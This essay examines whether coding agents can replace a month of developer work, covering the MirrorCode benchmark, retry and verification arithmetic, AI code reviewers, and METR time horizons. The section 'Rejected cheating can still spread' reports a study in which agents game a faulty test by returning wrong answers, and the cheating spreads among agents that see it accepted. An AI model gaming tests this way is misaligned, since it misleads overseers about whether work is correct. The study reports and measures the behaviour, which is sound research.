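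Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, tests agents on long software projects. An agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program on any input, and it has the documentation and a set of example tests. The 25 programs include data tools, programming language interpreters, and software for cryptography and compression.

To pass, the new program must give exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. A table of memorized answers would therefore fail. The original program isn't available during grading, so the agent can't secretly pass the work on to it. Epoch AI explicitly told an agent to cheat, and the agent did not succeed.

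The benchmark's human times are its weaker part because they are Epoch AI's estimates, with wide ranges, and not times from engineers who rebuilt the programs. One program, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it, or between half a working month and a little over four. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

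Even the best versions of gotree technically failed, because they passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and missed an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, and most users would agree. The automatic check is stricter here than a customer would be, whereas the usual problem with tests is that they are too lenient.

Based on METR's curve, Opus 4.6, the previous version, would succeed on between 8% and 24% of tasks that take as long as gotree. A result on one program isn't enough evidence to contradict that curve, but it is consistent with the idea that agents get much further when they can compare everything they write with a finished original.

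In June 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Opus 4.7 scored highest, solving 56% of tasks. Success depended heavily on the size of the program. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex programs, which Epoch AI thinks would take a person months. An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, according to a passage quoted by Clark (2026). A mathematics package and a program for verifying email senders were also especially hard.

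In the summer of 2026, with an exact specification and a generous budget, the best agents could rebuild some programs that would take a person weeks, but none that would take many months. Agents can probably do more now, because Opus 4.7 is well behind the best current models. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows each attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days, so its scores are not comparable with those in the original paper. Epoch AI runs every task three times and reports the average, so the leaderboard is one of the few sources of an actual success rate on projects of this size.

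The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. However, agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed to rebuild some that did show signs of it. Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for their success, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped, and agents wouldn't have that help with a company's private code.

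Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, argues that the agents in the benchmark are learning about an unfamiliar system by experiment, and that very capable agents may learn about the world in the same way. The agents do have to design the experiments themselves. But they can check anything by running the original program, which gives a correct result immediately and at almost no cost. Few other things a developer needs to find out are as easy to check.

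### When there is no quick check

All of these projects had an exact target and a fast automatic check, and somebody had already solved each problem. The agents that built the compiler had GCC, the mathematicians' agents had published proofs and Lean, and MirrorCode's agents had the original program. The published classification had errors, so agents can succeed with a flawed existing solution if the check is perfect.

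The compiler project shows how much agents' progress depends on how their work is checked. The agents got stuck when they could see only that Linux failed to run. The same agents, using the same model, could move on once Carlini's comparison with GCC showed them roughly where the fault was.

Most of the remaining defects are also in qualities that the checks did not measure. The compiler's test suites measured whether programs ran correctly, and the code it produces is correct but slow. Lean checks logic, and the first Fermat proof is sound but repetitive and hard to maintain. Agents working for weeks towards one measure had little reason to improve anything else unless a person asked them to. For the compiler, Carlini assigned separate agents to remove duplicate code, improve the design and write documentation. He rates the code's quality as reasonable, though nowhere near an expert's.

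Agents have done less well on work that nothing like Lean can check automatically. Hong found that Fable 5.2, an early version of which reproduced the Fermat proof, still fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard on everyday work such as short research reports. Hong and colleagues point to the need to gather context, use tools and cope with the complexity that employees face. The time a task takes people can't explain the shortfall, because the proof would take them far longer than a short report.

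Some of the contrast comes from how the work was graded. Epoch AI's staff judged the whole product, while Lean checked only whether the proof was valid. If Mathlib's maintainers had graded the August proof by their own standards, they would have sent it back too.

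## Can checking and retrying make an unreliable agent dependable?

Someone can divide a large job into pieces short enough for an agent, check each piece, and have the agent redo any that fail. Agents have produced months of work this way on projects where a program could check every part exactly. The method might also work for other software, but its success depends mainly on how much bad work the check lets through, and the checks researchers have measured on ordinary software let through far too much.

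### A working month as 160 pieces

Suppose a working month consists of 160 one-hour pieces, and the month's work is right only if every piece is right. If failures are independent, an agent that gets each piece right 80% of the time has practically no chance of getting the whole month right. At 99% per piece, it gets the whole month right 0.99^160, or 20%, of the time. At 99.9% per piece, it does so 85% of the time. To reach 80% for the month, the agent needs about 99.86% per piece, or one failure in roughly 700.

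Now add a check that never rejects good work, and let the agent retry each piece until the check accepts it. Call the agent's success rate p and the share of bad attempts that the check misses m. An attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)m. Otherwise the check rejects it and the agent starts the piece again with the same chances, so rejections don't change the proportion of right to wrong work among accepted pieces. The chance that an accepted piece is right is therefore

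q = p / (p + (1 − p)m)

and the chance that the whole month is right is q^160. The agent needs 1/(p + (1 − p)m) attempts per piece on average.

If p is 80% and the check catches 99% of failures, q is 0.8/0.802, or 99.75%. The whole month's work is then correct 67% of the time. The table gives this chance for other agents and checks.

| Agent's success rate | No check | Check catches 90% | Check catches 99% | Check catches 99.9% | Attempts per piece, with a check |
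|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 85% | about 2 |
| 80% | 0% | 2% | 67% | 96% | about 1.25 |
| 95% | 0.03% | 43% | 92% | 99% | about 1.05 |

The quality of the check matters more than the agent's raw success rate because it has more room to improve. Raising the success rate from 50% to 95% multiplies the odds that an accepted piece of work is right by 19, while raising the share of failures that the check catches from 90% to 99.9% multiplies them by 100. Accepted work is therefore much more reliable from an agent that fails half the time with a check that catches 99.9% of failures than from one that fails one time in 20 with a check that catches 90%. For an 80% chance of getting a whole month's work right, an agent with an 80% success rate needs a check that catches about 99.4% of failures.

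Real checks also reject some correct work. If the 99% check also rejected a third of correct pieces, the agent with an 80% success rate would need nearly 1.9 attempts per piece. Its chance of a correct month would fall from 67% to 55%, because each extra attempt is another chance for bad work to pass.

The chain model is stricter than most projects, where later work exposes some earlier mistakes and users tolerate small defects. But it is too optimistic in assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success and that pieces that are correct separately will be correct together.

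### Pieces the agent can't do

Agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, which limits what retrying can do. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. On a test of 128 problems, an older model, Llama 3 8B, succeeds in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems. Switching to a different model may not help either. All 175 agent systems in the public records of SWE-bench Verified have failed on the same 26 of its 500 problems.

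When the agent can't get a piece right, retrying until the check accepts an answer is dangerous, because any answer it accepts will be wrong. One such piece among the 160 is enough to spoil the month's work.

Limiting the number of attempts is an easy remedy. Suppose the agent cannot do three of the 160 pieces and succeeds on 80% of its attempts at the others, the check catches 99% of failures, and a person takes over any piece after five rejections. The check then has an 86% chance of catching every bad attempt at the three impossible pieces. If the person makes no mistakes, the whole month's work has a 58% chance of being right. The agent would fail five times in a row on only about one in 3,000 ordinary pieces, so the limit adds little to the person's work.

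In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied retrying on short Python exercises. They accepted a model's first answer that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked it with a much more thorough set. When wrong answers were penalized, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts were free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so an answer that passes late is more likely to be wrong.

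### What a better check is worth

Another approach is to make many attempts and choose the best, rather than accept the first that passes. Interest in this grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that the share of problems a model solves at least once keeps rising over thousands of attempts. But someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. In Iyengar's mathematics example, Llama 3 8B eventually produces a right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer is right for only about 43%.

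*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) made 16 attempts at each software problem in SWE-bench Verified with two open-weight models. With the weaker one, a random choice among the attempts was right 22.6% of the time, and a perfect choice would have been right 51.4% of the time. When a model judged the patches, its choice was right 37.1% of the time, about half of the possible gain over a random choice. With the stronger model, judging the patches achieved about two fifths of the possible gain.

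*SWE-World* (2026) compared judges that choose among the same agent's attempts at a problem. The agent solved 55.0% of problems in one attempt. When it made eight attempts, two of the judges raised this to about 59.5%, while the best judge, which predicts test results, raised it to 68.2%, a gain about three times as large.

A check can also lower an agent's success rate if the agent has no second attempt. Iyengar reports that one agent solved 32.5% of SWE-bench problems when it submitted every patch. It solved only 25.1% when it submitted just the patches that an AI judge rated at least 50% likely to be right, because the judge also discarded correct patches. Strict checks worked better when the agent had at least four attempts.

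### What tests miss

Tests are the easiest way to check software, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that even improved test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in code written by language models. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, a check that catches 30% of its failures raises the chance that accepted work is correct to only about 85%.

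Checking is less reliable when the agent writes its own tests after the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and asked for tests that would expose the faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. A model that has misunderstood a task can repeat that misunderstanding in its tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes tests that pass only if the program repeats its mistake, so a correct program would fail them.

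Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to find, discarding any program that failed more than half of a benchmark's own tests, so their percentages are too low for ordinary failures, many of which are obvious. The comparison between the two kinds of test is more useful. It suggests that writing the tests from the task description, before any code exists, would be an easy improvement.

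A test suite good enough for one agent may also be too weak for a better one. On the short Python exercises, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. GPT-4o is itself old, so these figures don't describe today's agents. Still, the effect could cancel much of the benefit of a better agent. If an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 95% while the share of failures that the tests missed rose from 1% to 5%, the chance of getting a whole month's work right would stay at about two thirds.

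### How good AI reviewers are

AI reviewers read a proposed change and comment on possible defects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues tested the best of them on 1,000 changes to public projects, each with at least one bug that a person later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, at $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

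The rate was 79.6% for bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% for those they had missed. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on company code, where fewer bugs were visible in the change itself and finding the others required knowledge of the wider project. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix another bug. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and even Opus 5 ran code in less than a tenth of its turns.

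AI reviewers did much worse on a second benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). The strongest caught only about a third of known defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1%. The defects came from problem reports in SWE-bench, so all of them had made it into merged code. That explains part of the difference, but Opus 5 caught nearly two thirds of such bugs in the other benchmark, so the rest probably comes from the choice of models, instructions and projects.

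Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This assumes that people catch exactly half, which follows from how the researchers chose the bugs, and it leaves out bugs that nobody found. If a check caught 82.1% of an agent's failures and the agent succeeded 80% of the time, the whole month's work would be correct about once in 1,000 attempts. That estimate is too pessimistic if many failed pieces contain several bugs or an obvious one. Even so, the check would have to miss about one-thirtieth as many failures to give an 80% chance of a correct month.

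Telling a reviewer to look for more bugs is only a partial solution. *CR-Bench* (2026), the forerunner of CR-Bench-v2, found that reviewers either missed more defects or overwhelmed developers with comments of little use. In a retry loop, each false alarm makes the agent redo work that was already correct.

### Checks that fail together

Combining several weak checks is the natural way to build a strong one. If four AI reviewers each missed 28% of bugs and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 0.6%, which is close to what the chain requires.

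Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself.

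In Iyengar's data, eight AI judges accepted wrong mathematics answers about half the time on average. If they had erred independently, at least six of the eight would have accepted about 15% of the wrong answers, but at least six accepted a third of them. Taking a majority of nine judgements therefore brought no real benefit over relying on one for those problems. On science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, majority voting raised the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge, from different vendors, were often wrong about the same work.

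Programs written by different agents have similar faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people wrote the same missile-defence program. This time, coding agents based on 23 models wrote it in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 random cases. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 on a million cases, and 21 failed at least once.

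At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times as many as independent failures would produce. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. Instead of finding the smallest circle that contains three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent this.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which two better ones can outvote. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so the reduction is weaker support for voting than Ron and colleagues take it to be. Voting protects much better against mistakes that few programs make than against mistakes that many share.

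It can work extremely well when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh agent handled each move, and the system sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, k. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

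1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If an agent is right 80% of the time, requiring a five-vote lead gives it a 99.9% chance of getting each piece right and an 86% chance of getting the whole 160-piece month right. This takes about eight attempts per piece and no separate check. But the puzzle's moves were tiny, the researchers defined them in advance, and a computer could instantly compare two answers. Two correct programs for an hour-long task will rarely be identical, so voting on them first requires a way to tell which are equivalent.

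### Pieces that fail only when joined

Pieces of a program can each pass their own checks and still fail when combined. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example. One agent makes a shop's program faster by keeping copies of prices in memory, and changes the existing update function so that it discards old copies. Another agent, working at the same time, adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function doesn't discard the old copies, because the program kept no copies when the second agent started. Each change works on its own, but with both in place, customers see old prices after a bulk update.

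When Xia and colleagues built such conflicts into tasks on real code, 97% of the runs failed after merging. A message describing the completed change rescued 82% of those failed runs. But when they gave agents pairs of real changes from the history of Django, a large web project, only one of 834 runs had a new failure. Human developers had probably already resolved the conflicts in those changes, so the failure rate for agents working in parallel could be much higher than one in 834, though it is surely lower than 97%.

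Such failures also occur in less artificial work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a project in which agents wrote different parts of a program without agreeing on how the parts should connect. The first test of the whole program revealed nine failures. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) examined pairs of agents. When agents with contradictory requirements worked in parallel and failed, each agent's half had passed its own tests in 58% of cases. Nearly all of these cases produced a visible conflict during merging. When the requirements were compatible, in 53% of the failures the code merged cleanly but broke because the halves used different names or data formats.

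A month of work split into 160 pieces contains 12,720 pairs of pieces. If every piece were right and each pair had a one in 10,000 chance of conflicting, the finished product would be free of conflicts only 28% of the time. Most pairs in a real project have nothing to do with each other, and an agent that works on the pieces in order can read the earlier code. But someone still has to test the combined program, and a fault found at that stage may be hard to trace. Repairs can also break working code. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports 12 cases in which at least five previously passing tests failed after a coordinating agent edited another agent's part.

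### What checking costs people

AI review is cheaper than human review. An agent with an 80% success rate makes about 200 attempts to complete the 160 pieces, and having AI review all of them at $2.97 each would cost about $600. If a developer needed 15 minutes to judge each attempt, checking would take 50 hours, nearly a third of the working month.

AI reviewers haven't clearly reduced this burden. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per submission and 10% more submissions, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Contributors had also started submitting more work, so the reviewer's comments don't account for all of the increase. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, AI-written reviews helped expert developers find additional minor problems but no additional serious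 ones, and saved them no time.

Code from agents also seems to need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 28.3% of 33,707 agent submissions instantly, but that agents often abandoned others once a maintainer asked for changes. By flagging a fifth of the submissions based on details such as size and file type, a simple model identified 69% of those that would take the most effort to review.

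Many projects already leave much of their reviewing to AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written submissions with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 57.6% and people alone reviewed 8.1%. Maintainers may have read some of the agent-reviewed submissions without leaving a comment. Where they didn't, only agents reviewed the work, and they probably had some of the same blind spots as the agent that wrote it.

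### Rejected cheating can still spread

The formula assumes that a rejected attempt has no effect on the next one. But agents often see earlier attempts, their own or those of other agents on the same project. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one of those attempts is a cheat.

Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that code could pass only by returning a wrong answer. Agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could follow these instructions by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem. Writing code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test counted as cheating.

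Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions and told them that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. This 99.4% catch rate is about what the 160-piece chain requires, although the reviewer used the same model as the workers. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. In a second experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to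 68%.

One explanation is that agents take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. Even a rejected cheat shows the next agent a method that passes the test, which would explain why so many agents copied it anyway. Each copy is another bad attempt the reviewer has to catch, so the agent's effective success rate falls even if the check is as good as before.

The cheating spread through larger groups too. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

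These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary projects. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so agents could pass only by cheating. In most experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. Most of the 20,111 agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading. Some evidence suggests that starting again with a fresh agent helps. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%.

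### Where a check is strong enough

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case in which retrying works. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense when writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. If the checker misses nothing, m is zero and every accepted piece is right, however poor the agent is. An agent that succeeded only 5% of the time would still finish the 160 pieces after about 3,200 attempts. This helps explain how Anthropic's agents could complete a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem despite approving false statements. Machine checking also saves human effort, since mathematicians needed months to verify Wiles's original 129 pages.

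The same method can apply to software. A developer writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do, and the agent supplies the program and a proof that it meets the specification. But the checker can't verify that the specification describes what the developer wanted. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a program can pass because its specification is too weak. For example, a specification for sorting a list might require the result to be in order but not to contain the original items, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

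Such mistakes are not rare. While building a benchmark, *AxDafny* (2026) had an AI judge compare 250 specifications with the original problems, and 14 of them (5.6%) needed correction. One allowed duplicates in what should have been a set of different objects. If each of the 160 pieces had its own specification and 5.6% of those were wrong, the whole month's work would be correct only about once in 10,000 attempts, even with a perfect proof checker.

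People therefore still have to decide whether a specification or a set of tests matches what the software should do, and to judge qualities that nobody has managed to specify, such as whether the code will be easy to maintain. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were relatively better at spotting maintainability problems, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. That suggests running automatic checks on every attempt and having people read the specifications, the design and the pieces the agent has repeatedly failed on.

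## Could an agent that is reliable for an hour replace a month of a developer's work?

The calculation with 160 one-hour pieces took it for granted that somebody had already divided the month's work and written full instructions for every piece. In a real project, much of the developer's month goes into exactly that. The argument that an agent could replace the month anyway runs as follows:

1. A month of a developer's work divides into pieces that take about an hour each.
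2. The agent does one-hour pieces reliably.
3. Someone or something divides the work, puts the pieces in order and joins the results.
4. Therefore the agent can replace the month.

An agent that is reliable for an hour could do a month of a developer's work if the month divides into hour-long pieces and the agent fails on only about one piece in 700, after checks and retries. But there are good reasons to doubt that most months divide this way, that an hour on a benchmark is the same as an hour of a developer's time, and that agents can divide the work themselves.

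### Pieces that nobody can list in advance

The argument works only if someone can describe each hour-long piece of work before the agent starts on it, which is harder than dividing a month into hours after it is finished. METR's distinction between one long task and many short ones matters here.

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers send one order to two addresses. On the first morning, the developer lists the obvious changes to the checkout form, the database and the page that the warehouse uses. On the second day, she finds that the invoicing program calculates tax from the order's only address. She could rewrite that program, which would take two weeks and need the accountants' agreement, but she chooses to store each purchase as two linked orders instead. A few days later, she finds that this breaks the discounts, which depend on an order's total, so she and the sales team have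 to decide how to split a discount between the two orders. Their decision determines how refunds should work.

Most of the resulting pieces would suit an agent that is reliable for an hour. One might be "when a customer returns goods from a linked order, refund that order's share of the discount", but nobody could have written that instruction on the first morning. An agent could have completed every item on the original list and passed the tests for each one, yet still delivered a shop that charges the wrong tax.

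The most valuable hour in this example was the one the developer spent reading the invoicing code and noticing the problem. That hour produced no code, but it changed nearly all the work that followed. It is also the hour an agent could most easily get wrong without anyone noticing, because missing the problem would not cause a test to fail.

Some months of work are much easier to divide. If the job is to convert 160 unrelated files, an agent that reliably converts one can do them all. In other projects, the steps depend on each other, but there is a good way to find the next one. Nobody had to write a list of pieces for the agents that built Anthropic's C compiler, because failing tests showed what was still missing. For the argument to work, a project therefore doesn't need a complete plan on the first day, but it does need a dependable way to find the next piece of work. The online shop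 project lacks this, because a problem with an invoice goes unnoticed until a customer complains.

A developer could work out what needs doing and describe each piece to the agent as it comes up. If each description took 15 minutes, 160 pieces would take 40 hours. Checking about 200 attempts at 15 minutes each would take another 50. The developer would then spend 90 hours on a 160-hour project, which would save a lot of time but be far from replacing the developer. The 15-minute figures are assumptions, and a developer with good automatic checks could spend much less time.

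An agent that could manage several dependent steps in one run would need fewer instructions, because it could act on what it discovered along the way. METR's estimates of 50% success on tasks that take people about a working week suggest that agents increasingly can do this. But this argument relies on agents being reliable on long tasks, so it doesn't support the claim that reliability for an hour is enough.

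### An insider's hour and a newcomer's hour

METR's human testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but no history with the project. METR says real work draws on context that its tasks leave out, such as earlier conversations, familiarity with the code, and tacit knowledge (things people know but haven't written down).

METR found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio applied throughout a project, an agent that is reliable on one-hour benchmark tasks would be reliable on pieces that take a maintainer only three to 12 minutes. A maintainer's month of work would take a contractor 800 to 2,880 hours. To have an 80% chance of getting all of it right, the agent could fail on only one in about 3,600 to 13,000 one-hour pieces.

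Those figures are probably too pessimistic for most projects. METR's comparison covered only a few problems, and when a project is new, no developer has prior knowledge of its code. The ratio should also fall over a month as a newcomer learns the code. A contractor who needs ten hours for a first repair may need two for the next one in the same part of the program. Whether the ratio falls for an agent depends on how much it retains from one session to the next.

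Writing down what insiders know should help agents with facts such as which existing function to use or how the project formats its code. It helps less with knowledge that people don't realise they have. In METR's 2025 study, for example, the instructions left out that one function should return nothing, presumably because nobody thought it needed saying.

Agents can also misread written instructions. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. An experienced colleague would make fewer such mistakes, partly because they know what the person giving the instructions usually wants.

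### Can an agent do the dividing?

It takes judgment to decide what to do next, what to leave out and how to tell whether the result is good, and to notice that the plan was wrong. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 report included tasks meant to test judgment in AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

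Designing an evaluation requires deciding what success would look like and how to measure it. Someone dividing a project has to do the same for each piece of software before handing it to an agent and checking the result. A model that can't do this well will struggle to supervise other agents, even if it writes excellent code.

Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can narrowly clear the bar and still not be worth using. It would help to know how often first drafts by METR's own researchers would clear the bar.

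Judgment may lag because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works well when a program can check the result, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. This is often true of a developer's design choices, whose faults may appear only when somebody tries to extend the program a year later.

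It is unclear how far these results apply to software planning, since neither task involved planning a software project. Faisal also notes that the suite has few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz, a contributor to the report, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

METR's reviews of individual models support the same conclusion, though. On a separate, open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. It concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully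 automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication. Frontier research is also harder than most developers' work, so a model that can't automate it could still be able to do a month of ordinary work at a software company.

A person could still divide the work, as people largely did for the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The premise that "someone or something" divides the work would then be true, but the calculation should include that person's hours.

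### How reliable are people on the same tasks?

People also fail METR's tasks surprisingly often. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post written around the time METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, argues that METR's usual fixed success rate of 50% or 80% is therefore the wrong test of whether agents have reached human level. If people's success also falls as tasks get longer, an agent could outperform them at every length and still never reach 50% on the longest tasks. A fair test would compare agents with people at each length.

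The post applies this test using the curve METR fitted to its human testers. Their 50% horizon was 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. But their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they were more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks over about 4.5 hours. The curve puts the testers' success rate at 22% on 16-hour tasks. The post extrapolates this to about 3% for a month-long task, which fits the curve only if a month means 720 hours, including nights and weekends. For a working month of 160 hours, the curve gives about 7%.

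METR puts little weight on these success rates because the testers' failures partly reflect how they were paid. METR was collecting successful attempts to time, and it paid bonuses for speed, so testers who realised a task would take too long often gave up and tried to earn the bonus on another.

The post's calculations show how much this matters. By its estimate, people overtake GPT-5 on tasks longer than 4.5 hours. Opus 4.5's success rate fell almost as slowly as the testers' as tasks got longer, so people would overtake it only at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The post warns against taking that number literally. If well-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5 would be more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than 36 minutes.

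The same method gives a rough comparison for late 2026. The table assumes that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and that its success rate follows METR's curve, with a β of 0.86, as tasks get longer. As in the post, the stronger groups of people are predicted to succeed as often as METR's testers on one-minute tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly.

| | Success on 16-hour tasks | Success on 160-hour tasks |
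|---|---|---|
| METR's testers | 22% | 7% |
| People who manage 50% at 16 hours | 50% | 30% |
| People who manage 80% at 16 hours | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 23% |

The agent succeeds far more often than METR's testers at both lengths. It succeeds more often than the middle group on two-day tasks but less often on a month's work, and less often than the strongest group at both lengths. The human and AI figures come from different versions of METR's suite, and METR never timed anyone on a month-long task, so every figure in the last column is an extrapolation. The only firm conclusion is that the answer depends on a human success rate that METR did not set out to measure.

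A reader's comment under the post raises a more basic problem. It is unclear what a 50% chance of success on a year-long task would mean for a hired professional, since surely it wouldn't mean that the person would still be unable to do it after ten years. The post's answer is that METR's tasks get harder as well as longer, so a very long one might be more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a year of routine programming. That is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it also means we can infer little from the 7% about an ordinary month, in which most developers complete most of what they planned.

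Developers manage this partly because, when they haven't finished on time, they can keep working, ask a colleague for help or persuade the manager to accept a smaller feature. METR's scoring doesn't include these options, and it would be unfair to allow them to people but not to agents. OpenAI's agents, too, completed many more tasks when a person could step in.

For a company choosing between a developer and an agent, comparing the two makes more sense than demanding a fixed success rate, but METR's testers are a poor substitute for the developer in that comparison. A fixed rate is better when the work must meet it regardless of who does it, as with software that handles payments. The post accepts that some uses need such a standard.

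### Trials of developers working with AI

Controlled trials measure how much faster people work with an agent's help, not whether the agent could do the whole month of work alone. METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025 and is now mostly of historical interest. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

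METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

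Both later estimates show a speedup, but both intervals include a slowdown. METR believes the true speedup was larger, mainly because the trial was missing the people and tasks that would benefit most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it.

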